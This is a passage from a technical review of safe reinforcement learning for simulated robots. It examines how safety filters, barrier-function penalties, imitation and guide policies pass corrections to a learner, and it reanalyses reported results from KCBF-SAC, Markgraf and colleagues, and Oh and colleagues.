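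This matters for the quadrotor experiments, in which a simulated drone flies in a vertical plane and must stay above a minimum altitude. In *safe-control-gym*, the benchmark behind these tasks (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), thrust determines the drone's acceleration. Thrust changes the altitude only after it has changed the velocity, so a barrier based on altitude alone barely responds to the current action. Kushwaha and Biron report ‖a‖ = 0.0000547 for that barrier. They switched to a weighted sum of the altitude above the minimum and the vertical velocity, which raised ‖a‖ to 0.00221, about 40 times as much.

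That is still small, because ‖a‖² is about 0.0000049. With λ = 1, the pull is about 200,000 times weaker than under a squared-distance penalty with the same weight. How weak the pull is in practice depends on the units of the action. *LC-SAC* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes the drone's two actions as normalised thrusts. If each runs from −1 to 1, no two actions are more than 2.83 apart. The penalty then cannot exceed 0.00004, as long as some available action satisfies the constraint, in a task where the return is near 195. If ‖a‖ is measured in newtons instead, the relevant figure for the network is 0.00221 times half the thrust range, which is larger only if half the range exceeds one newton.

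The filter has the same problem. For the quadrotor, 2w‖a‖² is about 0.1. By the formula above, the filter therefore makes only 9% of the full correction and slack absorbs the rest, even when a fully safe action is available. If the reported numbers describe the problem the software solved, both the penalty and the filter were weak on this task.

One remedy is to divide each constraint by ‖a‖ before computing the penalty, as *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) does for linear constraints. The paper also leaves the result unsquared, so the pull is equally strong at any distance outside the set. With a single constraint, such a penalty holds proposals at the limit as long as the critic's slope is smaller than the penalty's weight. But in states where the action hardly affects h,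 the distance to the safe-action set can be enormous, and the divided penalty would pull hard toward an action that the motors can't produce. The plain shortfall stays moderate in such states.

Another option is to adjust λ automatically during training. In LC-SAC, which penalises violations of a stability condition instead of a barrier, λ rises while violations exceed a tolerance and can fall again afterwards. This would have been too slow to fix the quadrotor penalty. With the LC-SAC step size of 0.001 and violations of at most 0.00004, λ would grow by at most about 0.02 over 500,000 updates, but it needs to grow by a factor of 200,000. The penalty can also be too large, as it was in an early version of LC-SAC for a drone flying in three dimensions. The violation measure reached 868, and at the maximum λ of 50, Kushwaha and Biron calculate a penalty of 43,400 against task rewards of 5 to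 10. The drone learned almost nothing. After they rescaled the learned model and corrected the stability measure, the return on the tracking task rose from 34 to between 125 and 136.

### Keeping the critic near its data

The penalty also keeps the actor's proposals close to the actions on which the critic has data, by pulling them toward the safe-action set. This matters because KCBF-SAC's actor loss evaluates the critic at proposals outside the critic's training data, which Kasaura and colleagues consider unprincipled. The penalty doesn't correct the critic's estimates for those proposals, but it limits how far those estimates can shift the actor's proposals.

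Kasaura and colleagues tested this design with and without a penalty on four simulated robots, with ten random seeds per setting. They used TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic actor, trained its critic on projected actions, and updated its actor at the raw proposals. The constraints limited torque or power, and the projection stayed on throughout. Some of the mean returns were:

| Robot and constraint | No penalty | With penalty | Critic trained on proposals, with penalty |
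|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, limit on total squared torque | −4.65 | 9.90 | 19.70 |
| Reacher, limit that depends on arm angle | 0.35 | 18.51 | 18.53 |
| Hopper, two combined limits | 987 | 2,245 | 3,261 |
| Walker, power limit | 1,479 | 4,694 | 4,898 |
| Walker, two combined limits | 856 | 931 | 4,102 |

Across the twelve constraints in the main comparison, the penalty raised the mean return in ten and lowered it slightly in two. Some gains were large, so the mismatch between proposed and executed actions can seriously hurt performance, and a penalty can correct this. It does not do so reliably, though, and in the last row it made almost no difference, while a critic trained on proposals did more than four times as well. Kasaura and colleagues recommend training the critic on proposals, preferably together with a penalty. Their penalty was based on distance, however, so these gains may not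 carry over to a shortfall penalty that is thousands of times weaker.

### What KCBF-SAC achieved

Kushwaha and Biron tested KCBF-SAC on six simulated tasks. In two, a cart balances a pole while staying within 0.2 m of the centre of its track. In another two, the quadrotor hovers or follows a path above the minimum altitude. The last two use walking and running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, with a limit on forward speed. They set η = 0.9, which lets the robot use up nine-tenths of its remaining room in one step. They trained with three random seeds and report averages over ten test episodes per seed. The table compares the results with plain SAC, which had neither a filter nor a penalty:

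| Task | Return: SAC | Return: KCBF-SAC | Violations: SAC | Violations: KCBF-SAC | Cost: SAC | Cost: KCBF-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 88.5 | 88.6 | 23.0% | 0% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| CartPole, tracking | 95.6 | 97.0 | 35.0% | 0% | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 196.0 | 195.5 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 195.8 | 170.6 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 31.4 | 32.3 |
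| Walker | 3,803 | 2,607 | 77.8% | 37.0% | 778 | 66 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,741 | 2,290 | 97.9% | 82.8% | 979 | 191 |

On CartPole, KCBF-SAC had no violations and earned as much reward as plain SAC. In the tracking task, the filter changed only about 0.02% of actions by the end of training. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that the actor had internalised the constraint. Thirty test episodes without a violation are encouraging, but they are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in ten episodes.

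On quadrotor tracking, the violation rate fell by 97%, but the return was lower and varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 32. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the variation to aggressive manoeuvres in which no available action satisfied the constraint, so the filter had to use slack.

KCBF-SAC did worse on the two running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah. Kushwaha and Biron's best comparison method on these was SAC with a Lagrangian term, which penalizes violations and increases the penalty's weight when their total is too high. This method beat KCBF-SAC on both measures on Walker, with violations on 3.3% of steps and a return of 2,801, but it barely reduced violations on HalfCheetah. Kushwaha and Biron attribute KCBF-SAC's trouble to its learned linear model, which poorly predicts the abrupt change in velocity when a foot hits the ground. The margin ρ was 0.0009 on CartPole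 and 0.0013 on the quadrotor, but 0.698 on Walker and 1.782 on HalfCheetah.

### Violations and cost disagree

The last two columns of the table complicate this account because KCBF-SAC's costs and violation rates disagree. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks, which include Walker and HalfCheetah, the cost is 1 for every step above the speed limit. SAC's cost of 979 on HalfCheetah therefore matches its violation rate of 97.9% over 1,000 steps. But KCBF-SAC's cost of 191 implies a violation rate of 19%, far below the reported 82.8%. On Walker, its cost implies a rate of about 7%, compared with the reported 37%. Even the lower rate is worse than the Lagrangian method's 3.3%.

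On quadrotor tracking, the discrepancy is in the opposite direction. For the learners without a filter, dividing cost by violation rate gives 240 to 270 steps on both quadrotor tasks, which suggests the cost counts unsafe steps in episodes of about 250. KCBF-SAC's cost of 32.3 would then mean violations on about 13% of steps, similar to plain SAC, although KCBF-SAC's cost varied greatly between seeds. The Lagrangian method had a cost of only 3.8 and a return of 194.3.

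The most likely explanation is that KCBF-SAC's violation rate counts the steps on which its own barrier function, h, was negative, while the other methods' rates count breaches of the benchmark's limit. The two can differ because the quadrotor's barrier adds vertical velocity to altitude, so a drone that is below the minimum altitude but climbing can have a positive h.

CartPole shows the same pattern. On the balancing task, KCBF-SAC and SAC both have a cost of 9.6, although KCBF-SAC has no violations and SAC violates the limit on 23% of steps. Kushwaha and Biron report that KCBF-SAC's lowest barrier value was about 1.94, but with a limit of 0.2 m on each side, the distance to the nearer limit can never exceed 0.2 m. A limit near 2 m would fit the reported value, and a cart that stays near the centre would then almost never need its filter. The 0.02% intervention rate could therefore reflect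 a loose limit.

Another reason to doubt that the filter was effective on CartPole is that the current action barely affects the cart's next position, since the force sets the cart's acceleration in Yuan and colleagues' equations. Kushwaha and Biron fixed this problem for the quadrotor, but they kept a barrier based on position alone for the cart and do not report ‖a‖ for it.

KCBF-SAC changed cost little or not at all on CartPole and the quadrotor, but changed it a lot on Walker and HalfCheetah. This is nearly the opposite of the published interpretation.

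### Why HalfCheetah slowed down

KCBF-SAC's return on HalfCheetah was 70% lower than SAC's. Kushwaha and Biron argue that the large margin made the filter's constraint trivially satisfied, which left the filter inactive, while the actor penalty kept discouraging high speeds. Both can't happen at the same step, because the penalty and the filter use the same a and b. If every action satisfies the constraint, the penalty and its slope are zero for every action.

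The error seems to be in the first statement. Kushwaha and Biron note that (1 − η)h + ρ is negative once the robot is far enough above the speed limit, and they infer that any action then satisfies the condition. But the predicted next h must exceed that number, and at such speeds it is even more negative. They define the barrier h as the speed limit minus the forward speed, and Safety-Gymnasium's limit is about 3.21 m/s. At 5 m/s, h is −1.79, and the condition requires a next h of at least 0.1 × (−1.79) + 1.782 = 1.60. The robot would have to slow to 1.61 m/s within a single step, which is practically impossible.

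A robot at constant speed satisfies the condition only if 0.9h is at least 1.782, which means a speed of at most 1.23 m/s. The margin therefore lowers the effective speed limit from 3.21 to 1.23 m/s, and the penalty is positive at every constant speed above that. These figures assume that h is in metres per second, which is doubtful, because the reported minimum of −18.8 would mean a speed of 22 m/s. But a large ρ makes the constraint stricter in any units.

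The penalty may therefore have slowed the robot, as Kushwaha and Biron say, but the filter probably did too. Both effects depend on ‖a‖, which Kushwaha and Biron don't report for HalfCheetah. If ‖a‖ was below about 0.007, the filter made less than half of each correction, and the penalty's slope at 5 m/s was less than 0.05, compared with critic values in the hundreds for a fast policy. If ‖a‖ was much larger, the penalty could have mattered, but the filter would usually have braked hard as well.

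Much of the lost return also comes from obeying the speed limit. HalfCheetah's reward is mostly its forward speed, and Safety-Gymnasium sets the limit at half the top speed that a PPO policy reached after a million training steps. A robot that ran at the 3.21 m/s limit for 1,000 steps would earn about 3,200, which is 59% less than SAC's 7,741. KCBF-SAC earned 2,290, about 900 less than that. An effective limit that is too strict could explain the remaining gap, whether the penalty or the filter enforced it.

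### The missing comparison

Training KCBF-SAC with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged would isolate the penalty's effect on the intervention rate, but Kushwaha and Biron report no such run. Their only ablation varies η on Walker. Comparing KCBF-SAC with plain SAC doesn't isolate the penalty, because plain SAC also lacks the filter and the critic trained on executed actions. The experiments therefore can't show that the penalty caused the low intervention rate on CartPole. The filter alone might have produced it by changing which states and actions the critic learned from, or the task might rarely have brought the cart near the filter's limit.

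They also don't report a test with the filter off. An intervention rate of 0.02% suggests that the actor would behave almost the same without its filter, at least in the states it visited with the filter on. But a single correction in 5,000 steps can prevent a crash, and without it the actor may reach states it never saw in training.

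## Other ways to pass the filter's corrections to the policy

Kushwaha and Biron can compute their actor penalty because they have the filter's constraint in the form a·u ≥ b. Some filters don't provide such a formula, but every filter turns a proposed action u into an executed action v, and the difference between them can be used at several points in learning. In the table below, r is the reward, s the state, Q the task critic, and c and w are weights the designer chooses.

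| Method | What changes |
|---|---|
| Constant reward penalty | The reward becomes r − c whenever v differs from u |
| Squared reward penalty | The reward becomes r − w‖u − v‖² |
| Per-sample loss | The actor minimises −Q(s, v) + w‖u − v‖² |
| Penalty critic | The actor minimises −Q(s, v) + P(s, u), where P predicts the discounted sum of present and future w‖u − v‖² |
| Imitation | The actor minimises ‖u − v‖², with v taken from stored data |

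Most of these ideas are several years old. Markgraf and colleagues cite Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) among the studies that subtract a penalty from the reward, and they cite Chen and colleagues (2021) for the squared-distance loss. Pham and colleagues (2018) used two updates in a row, one for the proposed action with a penalty and one for the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues proposed the penalty critic themselves.

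### Penalties in the reward

A constant penalty is the same however much the filter changes the action. For the robot at p = 0.8, where the limit is 1.0 m/s, proposals of 1.1 and 1.9 m/s receive the same penalty c. An exact critic's value then drops suddenly at 1.0 and stays flat above it, so a deterministic actor that proposes 1.9 still gets no gradient.

A stochastic actor does get a signal, because its safe draws now receive more reward than its unsafe ones, but the signal weakens as the actor gets worse. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the pull on the mean is 1.33c when the mean is 1.0 and only 0.18c when it is 1.6, because at 1.6 nearly every draw receives the same penalty. The squared penalty's pull instead grows, from 0.24w at 1.0 to 1.2w at 1.6. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none in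 Markgraf and Althoff (2023). They also report that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later found the same on real quadrotors.

Reward penalties are easy to add because they don't require changing the learning algorithm or differentiating the filter. The penalty also becomes part of the return, so the critic learns to predict future penalties along with future rewards.

### Present and future corrections

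A per-sample loss includes only the correction at the present step. Suppose the robot's actor proposes 1.8 m/s wherever it is close to the wall, and consider what happens after different proposals at p = 0.8:

| Proposed (m/s) | Executed | Correction now | Correction at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.15 |
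| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |

The per-sample loss pulls the proposals of 1.9 and 1.1 down toward 1.0. It is zero for the last three proposals, although they lead to different corrections a step later. A value function that includes penalties keeps rising as the robot slows from 1.0 to 0.2, so it favours slower approaches even among safe ones. A reward penalty or a penalty critic can therefore steer the robot away from states where it would need large corrections.

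The penalty critic trains much like an ordinary critic. Its target for P(s, u) is

w‖u − v‖² + γP(next s, next u)

and its input is the proposed action, so its slope reaches the actor without passing through the filter. The task critic's slope still passes through the filter and loses its normal component there. For algorithms such as A2C, whose critic takes only the state as input, Markgraf and colleagues note that the penalty critic is equivalent to a reward penalty.

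Markgraf and colleagues repeated their fixed-state test with each remedy. With the per-sample loss, the proposal moved to the boundary of the safe-action set and stopped, while with the penalty critic it continued into the interior. The proposal stops under the per-sample loss because the loss's slope, 2w(u − v), shrinks to zero as the proposal nears the boundary. Each small update removes a fixed fraction of the remaining excess, so the proposal never crosses. If something else moves it across, such as an update for another state, the actor receives the task critic's full slope, which can then determine how the proposal moves.

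An exact penalty critic would have the same difficulty in the robot example. All proposals above 1.0 lead to the same next state, so they differ only in the present correction, whose slope shrinks toward zero near 1.0. Just below 1.0, the predicted future penalty has a clear slope toward slower speeds. A neural network tends to blend the two slopes at 1.0, which pushes the actor into the interior. This approximation error can help, as it can with the flat critic.

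The inward pull also depends on how the actor behaves later. If the actor learns to propose at most 0.5 at p = 0.9, the filter has nothing to correct there, and the penalty no longer gives the robot a reason to slow down earlier. For a stochastic actor, some of the pull remains because a few sampled actions near the boundary will always exceed the limit.

The per-sample loss accounts better for delayed failures when the filter looks further ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains a four-legged robot with PPO and an "anticipation loss" that reduces the gap between the policy's actions and the filter's. The filter predicts safety over the next H steps, so it can correct an action that would lead to a fall several steps later. Longer horizons prevented more of these delayed failures but made the network harder to train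 and sometimes too cautious under unfamiliar conditions.

None of these methods can correct each state independently, because the same network proposes actions for every state. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) shows that, with a squared-distance loss, the combined movement of the proposed actions generally differs from moving each one directly toward its safe-action set.

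### Which remedy worked where

Markgraf and colleagues tested the remedies on four simulated tasks. In the first two, a controller balances a pendulum and holds a quadrotor at a set point. In the energy management task, the controller runs a battery and a heat pump to keep a building between 18 and 24 °C while trying to limit the electricity bill. In the navigation task, a point-shaped robot has to reach a goal on a map with three obstacles, at least one of which is between the start and the goal.

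They used TD3 for deterministic policies and A2C for stochastic ones, with seven training runs per setting and ten test seeds per run. Each remedy ran with weights w of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The filter stayed on during the tests. The table gives the mean TD3 return at the best of the four weights, with the mean number of interventions per episode in brackets:

| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with reward penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with per-sample loss | Same, with penalty critic |
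|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −10.5 (4) | −8.1 (1) | −7.5 (17) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Energy management | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |

Both the per-sample loss and the penalty critic fixed the convergence problems TD3 had when the filter was part of the policy, and both raised the return on all four tasks. In Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests, at least one of the two matched or beat the reward penalty on every task.

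The penalty critic had the higher return on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy management tasks, but the per-sample loss did better in navigation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to how well safety and the task agree. A balanced pendulum is both safe and successful, so the best action often lies inside the safe-action set, where the penalty critic can reach it. In navigation, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary of the set, and the per-sample loss moves the actor there directly.

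The explanation fits the mechanism, but the differences are small compared with the spread of the results. The two remedies are 5 points apart in navigation, with standard deviations of 18 and 19, and 0.6 apart on the pendulum, with standard deviations of about 6. Choosing the best weight from the test results also favours methods whose results vary more across weights.

The highest return often didn't come with the fewest interventions. On the quadrotor, the per-sample loss raised the return by 17 points, but the filter still intervened at almost every step, apparently 193 out of 200. One would expect this from a loss that stops at the boundary, although the count doesn't show how large the corrections were. In energy management, a reward penalty with a weight of 1 or 2 eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1 and −20.9, respectively.

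For A2C, the two placements of the filter give identical policies, so fewer columns are needed:

| Task | No remedy | Reward penalty | Per-sample loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 (170) | −24.6 (0) | −7.1 (12) |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 (200) | −50.3 (64) | −58.6 (198) |
| Energy management | −14.1 (17) | −13.4 (2) | unclear |
| Navigation | −19.5 (57) | −22.0 (66) | −24.8 (44) |

The entry is missing because the published per-sample results for energy management are identical for A2C and TD3 down to the last digit, which is probably a copying error. Markgraf and colleagues write that, with A2C, penalty-based methods usually beat the per-sample loss. That holds for the quadrotor and navigation, but on the pendulum the per-sample loss did clearly better at all four weights, with returns between −7.1 and −8.0, compared with −24.6 to −156.4 for the reward penalty.

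The size of the penalty may explain this. Agreement between safety and task can't, because the pendulum is the clearest case of agreement. The pendulum's actions range from −8 to 8, so if the penalty uses those units, a correction of 2 at w = 1 subtracts 4 from the reward in a single step. A good controller loses only 7 or 8 in a whole episode. Such penalties could easily outweigh the task reward in A2C's advantage estimates. The per-sample loss never enters those estimates, which would make it less sensitive to w.

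A reward penalty failed in another way on the navigation task. With A2C and a penalty weight of 1 or 2, the filter intervened at all 100 steps, compared with 57 without a penalty, and the return fell to −50 and −56. More interventions need not mean a larger penalty, because the penalty depends on the squared size of each correction, so a hundred corrections of 0.1 add up to the same penalty as one correction of 1.0. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of weighing the task against safety, and to A2C's already strong performance there without a remedy.

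### The cost of differentiating the filter

Putting the filter in the policy instead of the environment made TD3 training take about 3.6 times as long for navigation, 6 times for the pendulum and 12 times for the quadrotor and energy management. The reward penalty added no measurable time. Navigation slowed down least because its filter only checks whether an action lies in a given set. The other filters check whether all possible next states lie in the safe set, which requires solving a larger optimisation problem.

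This extra work comes from passing the task critic's slope through the filter, not from the per-sample loss or the penalty critic. The slope of the per-sample loss is 2w(u − v), which needs the filter's output but not its derivative. A designer could therefore avoid differentiating the filter by combining this loss with a task critic evaluated at the raw proposal, as in KCBF-SAC.

The filter could also rescale actions instead of projecting them. Walter and colleagues consider both kinds of filter. For the robot at p = 0.8, a simple rescaling would map the range from −2 to 2 onto the range from −2 to 1.0, so that 1.1 becomes 0.33 and 1.9 becomes 0.93. Different proposals then have different outcomes, so the gradient does not vanish. But the filter also changes safe proposals. An actor trained this way has to propose 2.0 to move at 1.0, so it would rely completely on the rescaling.

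### Imitating the filter

If the filter recomputes v for the actor's current proposal, imitation is equivalent to the per-sample loss because both have the slope 2(u − v). Imitating stored actions is different because the target stays fixed when the proposal changes. If the replay buffer contains an executed velocity of 1.0 at p = 0.8 and the actor has since learned to propose a better velocity of 0.7, plain imitation would pull the proposal back up to 1.0.

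Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, avoid this by giving more weight to executed actions that turned out well. They train teams of robots that share a space, and minimise

W‖u − v‖², with W proportional to exp(kA)

where A is the advantage of the executed action and k sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. Steps at which the filter intervened count extra. They estimate A with implicit Q-learning, a method that evaluates the critic only at actions in the buffer. The critic's guesses about unsafe proposals therefore never affect the actor.

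However, a filter that prevents collisions also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the actor can't learn from the buffer what to do in one. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore use artificial states in which robots are close to an obstacle, a wall or one another and moving toward it. In each state, a simple goal-seeking controller outputs an action, the filter corrects it, and the actor learns to imitate the corrected action. This training doesn't require robots to enter these states or gradients to pass through the filter.

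They also prove a bound on the effect of imitation errors for robots that set their velocity directly, like the one at the wall. If the actor never exceeds the filter's limit by more than e, the barrier function h never falls below −e/α, where α is the rate in the continuous-time condition. For the robot at the wall, α is 5, so an actor that is never more than 0.1 m/s over the limit overshoots by at most 2 cm. The error doesn't build up because the limit becomes negative past the wall. At 2 cm it is −0.1 m/s, so an actor that exceeds it by 0.1 m/s stands still. However, the training loss controls only the average error over the sampled states, so the guarantee depends on how well those samples cover the states the robot later visits.

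Imitation is particularly attractive for teams of robots because the filter has to coordinate every pair. For 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step and needed every robot's state and proposed action. The trained actor took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and used only what that robot could sense.

### Mixing in a safe controller

Some methods use a complete safe controller instead of corrections. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, present RL-AR, which executes a weighted average of two actions:

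executed action = βg + (1 − β)u

Here g comes from a controller that plans ahead with an approximate model and safety constraints, and u comes from a SAC actor. The weight β depends on the state and starts close to 1, so the safe controller dominates early on.

The average also solves a regularised problem. It is the action a that minimises

‖a − u‖² + β/(1 − β) · ‖a − g‖²

so β = 0.9 makes the pull toward the safe controller nine times as strong as the pull toward the actor. An earlier method by Cheng and colleagues (2019) used the same weight in every state.

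Tian and colleagues describe RL-AR as relying more on the safe controller in states it has explored less, though the algorithm doesn't count visits. It adjusts β to maximise the critic's value for the mixed action, using states from the replay buffer. Rarely visited states appear less often in the buffer and affect β less, so β tends to stay near its initial value in those states. But a neural network computes β, so training on common states could change it in rare ones.

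RL-AR regularises only the executed action. The actor trains with the ordinary SAC loss, which has no term pulling its proposals toward g. The weighted average of g and u can also be unsafe. At p = 0.8, with g = 0.5 and u = 1.9, a weight of 0.9 on g gives a safe 0.64 m/s, but a weight of 0.5 gives 1.2 m/s, which is over the limit.

Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR in simulations of a chemical reactor, a cart with a pole and two versions of blood glucose control, counting failures in the first 100 training episodes over five runs. RL-AR had no failures on any task, while plain SAC averaged between 19 and 99. The safe controller alone had no failures either, but RL-AR ended up with higher returns. When they made the glucose model less accurate, RL-AR began to fail only once two of the real parameters had dropped to about three-eighths of the values in the model. The safe controller caused all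 of those failures because it was planning with the wrong model.

Averaging can also preserve the gradient, because the executed action changes by 1 − β for each unit of change in the proposal, whereas a projection can reduce this to zero. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses a gradual transition for this reason. As the safety margin shrinks, its policy shifts toward safe behaviour and explores less, so a randomly sampled action is less likely to cause a violation.

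### From a safe guide to a student

A safe policy can also serve as a teacher. Yang, Simão and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), first train a guide in a controlled environment. The guide knows nothing of the eventual task. It learns to move around as much as possible while keeping safety costs low. A student then learns the real task with the reward

r + λ log π_guide(u|s)

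where π_guide(u|s) is the probability density the guide gives to the student's action. An extra reward for randomness goes with it, and together they penalise the difference between the two policies. The weight λ is the same one that the algorithm uses to penalise safety costs. It rises while the student is too unsafe and falls once the student is safe enough, so the guide's influence fades.

If the guide's actions follow a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation σ, the logarithm is a constant minus (u − g)²/(2σ²). The student's reward penalty then grows with the square of its distance from the guide's usual action. Unlike a penalty on corrections, it also applies to safe actions. If the guide usually moves at 0.4 m/s at p = 0.8, with σ = 0.2, a student that proposes a safe 0.9 gets about 3.1λ less reward than one that proposes 0.4. λ should therefore fall as the student improves.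 In Yang, Simão and colleagues' experiments, students trained with a fixed or steadily shrinking weight were no less safe, but they took longer to reach a good return.

The guide also steps in during training. The student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe event until the episode ends. In three simulated navigation tasks with ten seeds each, this kept costs below the threshold throughout training. Without these interventions, the student exceeded the threshold early on. The threshold applies to the expected cost of a whole episode, so the method allows a few unsafe steps and protects less well than a filter that checks every action.

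Yang, Simão and colleagues also compared their student with Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), in which an expert replaces the student's action whenever it differs too much from the expert's own. EGPO was safe during training, but the student it produced was not safe by itself. They attribute this to EGPO having no term that makes the student imitate its teacher. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that term.

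### Regularising the filter

Corrections also shrink if the filter becomes less strict. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, which trains the filter itself by reinforcement learning. The training takes place in a learned model of the robot, where failures do no harm. The filter gets a reward for every step without a failure and a large penalty for a failure. Entering a region where the model is unreliable also counts as a failure.

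In each state, the filter network outputs a vector y with a length between 0 and 1. Its direction determines which side of a straight boundary is safe, and its length determines how many actions the boundary excludes. For the robot at the wall, with velocities rescaled from −1 to 1, y = −0.25 gives a limit of 1.0 m/s and y = −0.1 a limit of 1.6 m/s. Training maximises the output of the filter's own critic minus a multiple of ‖y‖, so the filter excludes actions only if that helps to avoid failures. When Eisele and colleagues removed the ‖y‖ term on a cart-and-pole task, the filter remained reliable but became stricter, and the controller's return fell.

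Dyna-SAuR also penalises the actor by subtracting ‖u − v‖ from its reward. Like the penalty Kasaura and colleagues used, this one isn't squared, so its slope doesn't shrink near the boundary. Eisele and colleagues stress that the actor's replay buffer must then store the proposed action, because a critic trained on the executed action could not link the penalty to the proposal that caused it.

On the cart-and-pole task and a simulated walking robot, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods Eisele and colleagues compared it with. Their main ablations all changed the filter's training and left the actor's reward penalty in place, so they don't show how much that penalty contributed.

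## Whether the pull toward safe actions costs performance

Oh and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a safety filter does not reduce performance below that of the best policy that never fails, even though it takes options away from the learner. A short argument extends this result to a penalty on unsafe proposals, even though the penalty adds a second goal to the task. Real training departs from these conditions in several ways, and the penalty can then make a robot slower than it needs to be.

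### The theorem

The theorem compares two problems. In the first, the learner has no filter and must find the policy with the highest return among those that never fail. In the second, it trains in the filtered environment, where it may propose any action. Oh and colleagues show that an optimal policy for the second problem, run through the same filter, is also optimal for the first. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

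Apart from technical conditions, they assume that:

- the filter is perfect, as defined earlier;
- every episode starts in the maximal safe set;
- the dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time;
- the rewards are bounded.

The proof uses the Bellman equation, which the best achievable return V from each state must satisfy:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · expected V(next state) ]

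The first problem maximizes over safe actions only, while the second maximizes over all proposals, with each proposal replaced by the action that the filter executes. A perfect filter leaves every safe proposal unchanged and outputs only safe actions, so both maxima are over the same executed actions and the two equations are identical. With γ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal in every state of the maximal safe set.

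At p = 0.9, a perfect filter limits the robot to 1.0 m/s, so choosing among proposals from −2 to 2 m/s gives it the same options as choosing among velocities from −2 to 1.0 m/s.

The proof doesn't depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe one. Even a filter that braked hard after every unsafe proposal would leave the best return unchanged, because an optimal policy could avoid the braking by proposing safe actions, though such a filter could still slow learning.

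Markgraf and colleagues prove that the filter's placement doesn't affect the best return, but this leaves open whether the filter rules out a better policy. Oh and colleagues resolve this question by requiring the maximal safe set.

They also show that the filtered environment is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. An algorithm proven to converge on all such problems therefore converges here too, if its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold with the filter on. Such proofs exist for tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state-action pair, and for some idealised actor-critic methods. Algorithms that use deep networks generally lack them, so for most robot controllers the theorem describes the best attainable policy, but training may not find it.

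### Experiments with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a two-wheeled car. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or crossing the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

The researchers couldn't compute a perfect filter because the car's observations have 40 dimensions in one task and 72 in the other. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy to avoid failure, along with a network that predicts whether the fallback will succeed. The value-based filter relies on this prediction. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the proposal if the car safely slows almost to a stop. When either filter rejects a proposal,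 it executes the fallback's action.

SAC trained behind each filter, without any penalty for corrections. The first baseline was plain SAC, with episodes that ended at the first violation. The second was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which maximises the return while keeping the expected safety cost within a budget. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle:

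| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | Similar to plain SAC | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Fewer than either baseline | Similar to plain SAC | Similar to plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Most on Circle | High | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal | Much lower | Very low |

With much longer training, CPO caught up with the other methods on Goal and with plain SAC on Circle. Oh et al. suggest that the rollout-based filter helped on Circle because moving fast often leads to hitting the wall, and the filter kept those crashes out of the training data.

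The results fit the theorem, since neither filter lowered the return. They don't show how close any method came to the best safe policy, whose return is unknown. Plain SAC's return isn't an upper limit, because ending the episode at a crash forfeits all later reward and so discourages risk even without a filter. The comparison with CPO is less informative, because CPO's networks had 64 units per layer and SAC's had 256. Oh and colleagues also chose the value-based filter's threshold by comparing returns and violations across several settings.

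The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training and excludes any failures during the fallback policy's earlier training, which lasted 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long. Such failures would matter less if engineers can train the fallback in a simulator and reuse the filter for many tasks, as Oh and colleagues propose.

### A penalty leaves the best return unchanged

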